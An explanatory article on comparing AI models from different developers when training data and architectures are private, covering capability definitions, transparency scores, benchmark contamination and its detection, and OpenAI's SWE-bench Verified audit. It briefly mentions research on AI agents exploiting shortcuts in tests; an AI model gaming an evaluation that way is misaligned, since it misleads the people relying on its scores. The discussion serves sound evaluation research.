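# Comparing AI models across developers when training data and architectures are private

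## What a fair comparison needs and what developers keep private

People compare AI models mainly by their scores on shared tests. Suppose two large language models from rival companies take a test of 100 mathematics problems, and Model A solves 80 while Model B solves 65. Model A may be better at mathematics, which would matter to a customer choosing between them or a regulator deciding which needs closer watching. But A's training data may have contained some of the problems, the wording of the instructions may have suited A, or A may have had ten minutes for each problem while B had to answer at once. Any of these could produce a 15-point gap by itself, and the companies keep private most of the information that would rule them out.

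OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines model evaluation as measuring whether an AI model has a particular kind of ability or knowledge. Every evaluation needs a task, a dataset and a metric. To find out whether a model can do mathematics, a researcher might choose the task of multiplying three-digit integers, write 1,000 such problems as the dataset, and use the proportion of correct answers as the metric. Whether multiplication is a good proxy for mathematical ability is a judgement the researcher makes before running any model. A benchmark is a dataset with a metric that many researchers share to compare systems.

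A developer first pretrains a network on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions. The developer then makes it usable through post-training, which includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Post-training shapes how the model follows instructions, what it refuses, and how long it reasons before answering. Two companies may therefore start from similar base models and end up with products that behave very differently on the same test.

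### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists faced a version of this problem long before language models existed. They distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone or something does on a given occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to account for such slips, and for sentences so convoluted that listeners can't follow them because their working memory is limited. Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers who compare people with machines had almost entirely neglected the distinction.

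His best examples come from infants and apes. Babies know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands can hide this knowledge, and they drop their favourite toys with no apparent thought for where the toys will go. Psychologists found the knowledge with a test that didn't involve the hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, and the infants stared measurably longer at the floating ones. A chimpanzee that grows up among English speakers never learns to speak English, but it also has the wrong vocal tract for speech. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because the difference remained even when speech wasn't required, it became much safer to say that the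 chimpanzee lacked the competence.

Poor motor control and the wrong vocal tract are performance constraints. Firestone's examples are mostly hindrances, but conditions that help AI models matter just as much, so the term should cover any condition, other than the ability under test, that raises or lowers the score. Examples include prior exposure to the questions, a confusing answer format, and access to a calculator.

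Firestone offers three guidelines for a fair comparison between people and machines: putting human-like constraints on the machine, putting machine-like constraints on the human, and aligning the task to each "species". Human vision is sharp in the centre and blurry and nearly colour-blind towards the edge, while an image classifier may receive a picture that is equally sharp all over. The classifier also often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call the thing anything they like. An experimenter testing whether the two see alike should remove these differences before drawing conclusions from their answers.

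Firestone was writing mainly about comparing humans with machines at image classification. The same reasoning applies to comparing two machines, but experimenters can only equalize a constraint if they know it exists. Researchers could design around the infants' hands because anyone can see that infants are clumsy, and around the chimpanzee's throat because they knew enough anatomy to suspect it was a constraint. With a commercial model, the constraints may lie in the architecture and training data, which the company does not publish.

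A model may fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice mathematics question, for example, also requires the model to follow the instructions, match its result to one of four letters and print the letter where the marking software will look for it. These extra requirements are called auxiliary task demands. OECS credits the point to Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank's 2024 paper *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. If the demands mask ability more in small models, as the paper's title suggests, then giving every model the same test will exaggerate the gap between a small model and a large one. OECS also warns that researchers can reach drastically different conclusions about what a model can do depending on whether they read off the probabilities inside the model or ask it in words, and whether they allow a free response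 or force a choice.

### What it is to have a capability

So a model may fail a test of an ability it has, or pass a test of one it lacks. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, illustrates the second case with Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets every vase right only because he has seen them all before and memorised their labels, his perfect score is no evidence that he can detect a forgery. The same is true if he is really sorting the vases by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

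Harding and Sharadin propose that, roughly, a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some set of background conditions under which outputs best explained as directed at X reliably succeed at X across the relevant questions. "Trying" means only that being directed at X best explains the output, so the model need not have a will. Their behavioural test for trying is whether the output changes when a detail of the question that matters to X changes, and stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes.

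Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever comes next, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it still outputs 57 when 24 replaces 23. The model was repeating a number, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. A full evaluation on this account involves running many questions under several sets of background conditions, discarding the answers that fail the test for trying, and checking whether the remaining answers are reliably right under at least one set of conditions. An evaluator who has discarded most of the answers should not be very confident about the rest.

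The conditional account separates refusals from failures, which raw scores combine. Suppose one model refuses half the questions in a chemistry test and answers the rest correctly, while another attempts them all and gets half wrong. Both score 50%, but on the conditional account the first may well be more capable at chemistry, which matters to anyone worried about misuse. Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the responses people prefer, mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and has little effect on what it can do. Part of their evidence is that modest further fine-tuning easily undoes the effect. The argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, which aims to raise the success rate itself.

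The account has acknowledged limits. A behavioural test cannot separate two abilities that look the same from outside under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, nearly any change to the input matters, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. It is also unclear how far one must reword a question before memory of the original stops helping. Finally, the definition requires only that some suitable conditions exist, so one set of conditions can establish a capability, whereas a failure shows only that nobody has found such conditions yet.

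### Identical conditions and equally favourable ones

A model's score depends on the task and the test conditions, though rankings usually present it as if it depended on the model alone. The score of Model A on task t under conditions c can be written as S(A, t, c). The conditions include the wording of the prompt, any worked examples in it, the reasoning budget (the tokens, time or money a model may spend before it must answer) and the tools the model can use. They also include the model's prior exposure to the questions, which evaluators can't vary because the developer fixed it during training.

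The line between a model and the conditions it is evaluated under is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count only the core network as the model, defined by its architecture and its parameters (the numbers set during training). They count as conditions the component that cuts text into units for the network, the procedure that picks each output, and any hidden instructions or content filters. But they allow that anything that stays fixed across every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. For a product that outsiders can reach only through a website, that can include many components they may not know about.

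The word "standardised" covers two different aims. An evaluator may give every model identical conditions, fixing c and comparing S(A, t, c) with S(B, t, c). Or she may give every model conditions that are equally favourable to it, and compare S(A, t, c<sub>A</sub>) with S(B, t, c<sub>B</sub>), where c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> may differ. These can disagree about who wins. Go back to the two models, and suppose that the scores of 80 and 65 came from a prompt that demanded the final answer and nothing else. The evaluator now tries a second prompt, which tells the model to write out its working first. (The numbers are invented.)

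| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1: final answer only | 80 | 65 |
| Prompt 2: working, then answer | 78 | 88 |
| Each model's better prompt | 80 | 88 |

Model A beats model B by 15 points when both use Prompt 1, but B beats A by 10 when both use Prompt 2. When each model uses the prompt that suits it better, B wins by 8. Testing both models under identical conditions therefore doesn't settle which is better, because the ranking depends on which prompt the evaluator chooses.

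Harding and Sharadin argue for comparing models under equally favourable conditions. The same conditions can constrain different models differently, and they expect this, since differences in data, architecture and tuning are the reason for comparing models. They propose finding, for each model, the conditions in which it does best. This could allow cheating, for example with a prompt that contains the answer, but the requirement that the model be trying to do the task is meant to rule that out.

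There is also a reasonable case for giving every model the same prompts. Percy Liang and colleagues, who built the HELM evaluation framework in 2022, did this and deliberately avoided "model-specific incantations". They regarded prompts as part of how users behave, and ordinary users do not know the incantations. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what a user can do with it. They are right that these are different questions, but both matter. A company whose staff will type plain questions wants to know how well the models answer plain questions. A regulator who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon should test it under the most favourable conditions, because a person trying to make one will look for those conditions. Identical conditions also leave less to the evaluator's discretion, which matters when rival companies care about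 the result.

A harder problem with testing models under equally favourable conditions is that an evaluator can only find the best conditions among those she tries, which may not be the best possible. This search is called elicitation, and a developer has an advantage over outsiders because it knows how it trained its model. In practice, evaluators therefore tend to settle for equal effort, which may get much closer to the best conditions for one model than for another. Researchers have a similar dispute about comparing models with people. OECS reports that Evelina Leivada and colleagues want identical tests for both, while Andrew Lampinen and others want tests that suit the way each computes.

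### What developers withhold

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, is the best public record of what developers keep private. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which companies build many products. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. 34 indicators cover what goes into a model (data, computing power and methods), 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

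For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team approached 23 companies, and seven prepared reports on themselves. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell to 30%, from 74% a year earlier. For six more companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the team compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people independently scored every indicator for every company and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, and their clarifications raised scores by about ten points on average.

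The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The 2024 average was 58, but the two averages come from largely different tests, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine carried over unchanged. Some of the decline is still real. For example, AI21 Labs published the training compute of its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report published that October, still treats this edition as the current one, so the latest scores are for models that several developers have since replaced.

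The parts of the Index that bear most on comparing scores are these, with the share of indicators that each developer satisfied:

| Developer and model | Data acquisition | Data properties | Compute | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
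| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

Each gap in disclosure leaves some performance constraint uncontrolled. For training data, that constraint is contamination, or prior exposure to the test. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their model's capabilities, but none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test data. This was one of the five points IBM lost. Eight companies satisfied none of the indicators on data properties, which cover the size of the data, its mix of languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the material in a test on, say, Portuguese law was common or rare in a model's training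 data.

A model's architecture affects how it receives a task, including how much of a long document it can take in at once. Only five companies described their architectures in detail. Six companies (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) satisfied no indicator on basic model information, which includes a model's size, its components and the kinds of input it accepts. If auxiliary task demands affect smaller models more, an evaluator who does not know the models' sizes cannot judge how much of a performance gap comes from the format of the test.

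Training compute is mostly a cause of competence and does not act on the model during a test. Secrecy about it instead makes it hard to compare how much developers got out of the same resources. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used for the final training run, and Wan and colleagues observe that the models thought to have used the most compute come from the most secretive developers. The compute a model uses while answering is a performance constraint, because it is part of the reasoning budget. Again, only IBM and Writer published how much time and compute their models need for a specified task on specified hardware.

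About half the companies described the stages of post-training and what each was for, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven listed the capabilities they had specifically optimised for. Without such a list, an outsider cannot tell whether a model has had test-task training, which is training on material that resembles the test's type of task but does not contain its questions. If a model has trained on thousands of competition-style problems, some of its lead over a model that has not will come from familiarity with the format. An outsider also cannot easily tell whether a model is unable to do a task or was trained to decline it.

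Even developers' own tests are hard to check. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others need to repeat their capability evaluations. For the other ten developers that published results, the test conditions are at least partly unknown, including much of the harness, the software around the model during a test.

### Why one model does better

If evaluators managed to equalize the constraints and B still beat A, they would have good grounds for calling B more capable on that task, but they would not know why. B might have a better architecture or better training data, and a developer or regulator hoping to predict what the next model can do would want to know which. OECS cites a 2023 paper by Michael Frank, *Openly accessible LLMs can help us to understand human cognition*, for the point that inferences about how training data or architecture support an ability are feasible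 only with openly accessible models. To credit the architecture, a researcher has to know that the data were the same, or at least how they differed. Two closed models differ in both data and architecture, and the researcher can see neither.

Developers of "openly accessible" models vary widely in how much they disclose. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all release their models' weights, the learned parameters, so anyone can study the architecture. But each met only one of the five indicators on the properties of training data, the one for stating its size. Outsiders can therefore infer far less about these models' data than about their architecture. IBM was the only company in the Index to release code that lets others both train and run its model, and it met every indicator on data. It also put the total cost of a Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters at about $10 million, which is low for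 the industry. The top-ranked models come from companies that disclose much less, so the best evidence about why models differ will come from models that few people are trying to rank.

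## Unequal exposure to the test through training data

Developers rarely disclose how much their training data overlapped with the tests, so anyone comparing two published scores doesn't know which model's training prepared it better. Training data can raise a model's score a great deal even if it contains none of the test questions.

### Memory, rewording and practice

In the simplest case, exact contamination, a model is trained on a benchmark's questions and answers and may be able to repeat the answers without working anything out. This can happen because developers train language models on text copied in bulk from the web, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers. Leaving the benchmark's own file out of the training data does not prevent it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion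 forums and derivative datasets soon after release. A benchmark with restricted access can still get in when a developer merges datasets from many places, or trains one model on the outputs of another that was trained on the questions. Larger models memorise more text word for word, so two models trained on the same contaminated page may not gain equally from it.

In reworded contamination, the training data contain a test question in altered form. A test might include a problem about a train that covers 180 kilometres in two hours, while the training data include the same problem about a bus or in French. The model has then seen the solution and only has to apply it to the new version. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, reports experiments in which training on masked, noised or otherwise altered test questions raised scores almost as much as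 training on clean data from the same domain.

Test-task training gives a model practice at the kind of task a test uses. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions from other sources gets better at reading four options and printing the right letter, so its score rises on every multiple-choice test, including tests written after it was trained. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this is not malpractice, which is surely right, since developers are largely trying to close the gap between predicting text and answering questions. Some do it openly. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 put examples of instructions and responses into their pretraining data, and those of StableLM 2 rewrote some of theirs to look more like questions and answers. It can also happen indirectly. The developers of Gemma and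 Llama 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining data partly by benchmark scores, which favours data that resemble the benchmarks even if nobody looks for such data.

### How exposure can reverse a ranking

Let p be the share of a test's questions that a model saw in training, s its success rate on those questions, and a its success rate on the rest. Then

score = p·s + (1 − p)·a

Suppose that Model A scores 80% on a test, that 30% of the questions were in its training data, and that it answers 95% of those correctly. If a is its success rate on the other questions, then 0.80 = 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7a, which makes a about 73.6%. Model B scores 76%, and none of the questions were in its training data, so its success rate on unseen questions is also 76%. Model A's published score is 4 points higher than Model B's, but its success rate on unseen questions is about 2.4 points lower.

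An outsider who knows only the two published scores can't tell whether this has happened. If B saw none of the questions and s is 95%, A is still better on unseen questions as long as it saw less than about 21% of the test. If both models saw 30% of the test and s is 95% for each, B scores only 67.9% on unseen questions, and A leads by almost 6 points. Given the published scores, either model could be better by a margin that a buyer or regulator would care about.

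If a model saw a share p of the test questions in training, and its accuracy is s on those questions and a on the rest, exposure adds p(s − a) to its score. For a given p, the gain is largest when the model remembers the answers well and would otherwise have failed, so contamination distorts hard tests more than easy ones. The formula also covers reworded questions, probably with a lower s. It assumes that the seen questions are no easier than the others, which may be false, because popular questions are copied more often and may be popular because they are simple. It does not account for training on the test task, which raises a itself.

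### Correcting for practice by adding more of it

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, to measure how much practice matters. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step mathematics word problems. Developers heavily advertised their models' results on both tests between 2022 and 2024. The study included only models whose number of training tokens (the units of text a model reads) was public, so that pretraining compute could be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens.

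They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention practices that amount to test-task training. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c<sub>e</sub>) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, r is the accuracy of random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays around r until the model's compute passes a threshold c<sub>e</sub>, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

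To test whether newer models were simply better designed, the researchers gave every model three passes through the same practice material before testing it again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Older models gained far more from the practice, often improving by double digits from random guessing, as expected if the newer models had already trained on similar material.

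The researchers then reproduced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the larger older models on the same material for a single pass and comparing them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups received further training of this kind, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

Contamination could in principle have produced the original gap, since almost all the models came out after both tests. The best evidence against this comes from changing the format of two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Evaluators usually run these in a "cloze" format, where the model never sees a list of options and its answer is whichever completion it gives the highest probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also ran them in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options. The table gives the difference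 between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

| Test | Cloze format | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

If the newer models had memorised the answers, they should have done better in the cloze format as well. The same thing happened in reverse with MMLU, where the lead shrank to 0.8 points when the researchers removed the lettered options. So the newer models' lead over older ones of the same compute came mostly from being better at multiple choice, not from knowing more. The case is weaker for GSM8K, which has no cloze version, but if the newer models had memorised many of its answers, they should have kept more than half a point of their lead after the practice.

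The correction changes comparisons between developers as well as between years. Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat both Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models at any given level of compute, and every Pythia model did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the three families scored nearly the same for a given amount of compute. Across all 56 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Newer models' apparent progress per unit of compute shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

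Practice also changes the amount of compute at which an ability seems to appear. Before practice, models rose above guessing on MMLU at a pretraining compute of around 10<sup>22</sup> operations. After 64,000 practice examples, the older models did so at around 6 × 10<sup>20</sup>, less than a tenth as much. A small model that is only guessing on a test may therefore have an ability that a modest amount of fine-tuning would bring out.

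Even after this much practice, the models' scores still rose with compute, and the equation fitted them better than it had before fine-tuning. For GSM8K, however, working through 600,000 mathematics examples probably teaches some mathematics along with the format, and the correction can't separate the two. A developer that had already taught its model mathematics this way would lose its lead in the corrected scores, even though the lead was partly real. Whether that is fair depends on how the model will be used. A company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work should want the corrected score, because it will be supplying practice anyway, while a company that will use the model as sold should want the uncorrected one.

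In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, the same group (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later applied the correction to a much wider set of tests, fine-tuning 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a random pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the correction and 88% after it. The least typical benchmark, a set of open questions called NQ-Open, went from an average agreement of 0.23 with the others to 0.74. Much of the apparent difference in what models are good at seems to come from how much their training had already prepared them for each test.

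However, a model's score depends on which material it practises on. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a single small model on 1,000 examples from each of several mathematical reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. Many tests also have no official training set. Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with its answer. They first train the model on this example with reinforcement learning so that it learns the format. The model then answers the test questions repeatedly, and reinforcement learning rewards the answers that agree with the majority of its own attempts. The MATH500 score varied by less than 1% when they changed the starting example.

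To check whether training on the test's own questions, without their answers, inflates scores, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores were nearly the same. They then compared a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average in the groups' original papers, but the lead nearly disappeared after equal practice. Some of the 27 points may reflect differences in how each group ran its tests. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. So post-training can add real ability, but uncorrected scores don't show which developers have achieved this.

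### Why the correction rarely reaches closed models

All of these corrections change the model's weights. An outsider can do that when the weights are public, but with a closed model she can usually only send prompts and read replies. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that some commercial providers do not easily allow fine-tuning, and they attribute this problem to the provider. If a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, it runs the training on its own machines, and an evaluator has to trust that her 100,000 examples had the same effect there as they had on a rival's model.

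Putting a few worked examples in front of each question is a poor substitute for training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues included five in every MMLU and GSM8K prompt, and newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Five examples can't match the hundreds of thousands that a developer may have used in training. The cloze format removes much of the advantage on multiple-choice tests, but it requires the probability of each possible answer, which a developer need not reveal. If a developer has private practice material, an outsider can't give other models the same preparation, even with full access to their weights.

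The evidence for the correction therefore comes from fairly small open models. The largest had 70 billion parameters in the first study, 14 billion in the study of 24 benchmarks and about 7 billion in the Qwen comparison. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the difference between two leading closed models comes from practice. There is no obvious reason to think the amount is small, because their developers compete on published scores and have more money to spend on preparing for the tests.

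### Looking for contamination from outside

Contamination is a narrower problem than practice and has been studied more. The most direct way to detect it is to search the training data for the test questions, which requires access to that data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful search by researchers who had the data. They compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and finally for tasks with the same meaning. The last two steps are necessary because a search for identical text misses paraphrases. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how AI agents exploit shortcuts in tests, notes that questions can also leak through datasets built from a benchmark, even when no matching text remains. Comparing meanings is far harder for a pretraining corpus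 of trillions of tokens than for 1,535 tasks.

Outsiders normally can't run such a search. *Position* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed developers' practices and found that most models have no public figures on overlap with test data. It proposes that developers, who have the training data, report these figures themselves. Outsiders would then have an estimate of p for each model, though the estimate would be only as good as the developer's search.

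An evaluator who lacks the training data can look for traces of it in the model. A membership test tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data from the probability the model assigns to each successive token. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so the simplest version averages the logarithms of these probabilities and treats a high average as a sign of exposure. Other versions use only the least likely tokens, on the theory that a model will assign very low probabilities to at least a few tokens in a passage it wasn't trained on. The evaluator needs access to token probabilities and a threshold that separates text in the training data from text that is merely predictable.

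These tests work badly on current models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), a study of Arabic text, summarises systematic evaluations of them. In some, the scores for seen and unseen texts overlapped so much that they were hard to separate. In others, small changes in wording changed the result. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training, erases the differences in probability that the tests depend on.

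Contamination is even harder to detect in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined two ways it can occur. A developer may fine-tune a base model on test questions while turning it into a reasoning model, in which case later reinforcement learning hides the evidence. Or it may train a finished reasoning model on test questions with worked solutions, which leaves little evidence. Detection is difficult partly because detectors have only the questions and final answers, while the model learned from the reasoning in between, which developers don't release. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of making a model, so it can hide contamination even when the developer doesn't intend it to.

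Even a clear signal would be hard to interpret. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a study of contamination audits, cites a position paper titled *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model was Trained on Your Data*. To know how often a detection test raises a false alarm, an evaluator would need a similar model that had not seen the text, and no such model exists for a closed commercial system.

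Question-order tests avoid that difficulty. The questions in a benchmark file are usually in an arbitrary order, and a model that wasn't trained on the file is no more likely to favor that order than any other. An evaluator therefore feeds the model the questions in their published order, then in 99 random orders, and compares the total probabilities. An uncontaminated model would give the published order the highest probability only 1 time in 100. *Proving test set contamination in black-box language models* is based on this idea, and later work on contamination, such as *LeakScale* (2026), cites it. The method has the advantage that the evaluator can calculate its false alarm rate, but it still needs token probabilities and detects only one kind of exposure. A model trained on the questions one at a time from a forum, or on a shuffled or reworded copy, will pass. The calculation is also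 invalid if the published order isn't arbitrary, for example if the benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic.

An evaluator can also write a parallel test, with new questions as similar as possible to the old ones, and see whether the model does worse on it. If she compares only right and wrong answers, she needs only the model's replies. *LastingBench* (2025) describes a more sensitive method called PaCoST, which compares the model's confidence on each original question with its confidence on a newly made counterpart and treats significantly higher confidence on the originals as a sign of contamination.

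Parallel tests have to be large. Model A from the earlier example scores 80% on the published test and would score about 73.6% on new questions of the same difficulty. With 100 questions in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a drop of 6.4 points could easily be chance. With 500 in each, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the same drop would be unlikely to be chance. Writing 500 questions that match the originals in subject, style and difficulty is expensive, and if they turn out slightly harder, every model will look contaminated. Evaluators usually address this by comparing how far different models' scores drop, because a mismatch in difficulty should affect all the models in roughly the same way. They may also keep the new test secret, because models could be trained on it once it is published. The comparison can't reveal whether a model has practised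 the task, because a model that has will do well on both versions.

Splitting a test by date is a cheaper way to get new questions. The evaluator compares a model's results on material published before and after its training data ends (the cutoff), for example on successive years of a mathematics competition. She needs only the model's replies and the cutoff date. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which models often did better on datasets that were already public during their training. But a drop after the cutoff may only mean that the later questions are harder, or that they concern newer events or software. Developers don't always publish the cutoff, and there may not be a single date, since refreshing the data or adding post-training can expose the model to later material. A new competition problem may also be an old one in a different form.

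A canary string is a long random string that the makers of a benchmark must add to every copy of its files before the files leak. Developers agree to discard any document that contains the string, but this works only if every developer keeps the agreement. Outsiders can also use the string to test a model through its replies alone, because a model that can complete it from the first few characters was almost certainly trained on text containing it. That text may not have included the benchmark questions, since people also quote the strings when discussing them. A failure to complete the string shows very little, because the model may have been trained on a page where someone had pasted the questions without it, or may have learned to refuse such requests.

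### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The clearest recent evidence of contamination in leading closed models came from a simpler method, prompting them to reproduce what they had memorized. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of a programming benchmark that most developers cited when advertising their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

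OpenAI audited 138 of the test's 500 problems, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the hidden tests required a particular fix and rejected other correct ones. One required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the problem. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't ask for, and the rest of the faulty problems had assorted faults. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test, without counting any among the 362 that nobody audited.

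Contamination raises scores more on faulty problems. If a test requires a function name that no one could guess, a model that has never seen the fix will fail however well it programs, while one that remembers the fix can pass. In the formula, a is close to zero on these problems, so exposure adds nearly as much as it can. OpenAI first suspected this because its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the parameter had appeared in a particular later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. OpenAI did not show that memory explained all of them.

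To see how far the exposure went, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem's description, original fix and tests, and GPT-5 adapted its prompts as it went. A separate model judged how much each reply revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the answer. All three models reproduced some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem after a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a programmer's comment from the code that another fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one problem's description and fix from its identification number alone.

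This needed only ordinary access to the models, and a verbatim quotation of an obscure comment is much stronger evidence of contamination than a slightly raised probability. OpenAI was auditing its competitors, which is a reason for some caution, but it reported the same fault in its own model and published the exchanges. The method doesn't provide p, because it shows only that each model was trained on at least some of the problems, and a model may have been trained on others that it can't reproduce. So no one can use the result to correct the three models' scores or say which of them gained most.

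OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended that benchmark makers password-protect their files and that developers use canary strings to filter their training data strictly. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI suggested SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no complete fix reproduced from memory. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

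## How unknown architectures and tokenizers change the task

Models given the same prompt may still be doing different tasks, even when the questions are new and no model can have trained on them. Each system converts the prompt into its own internal units before the model processes it, and a developer that keeps its architecture private often keeps the details of this conversion private too.

### One prompt, two tokenizers

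A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Developers choose the vocabulary of possible tokens by running an algorithm over a large sample of text. The algorithm mostly gives common strings their own tokens and breaks rare ones into pieces. Tokenizers also split numbers differently. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that GPT-4's tokenizer cuts a long number into groups of three digits, while some others cut it into single digits.

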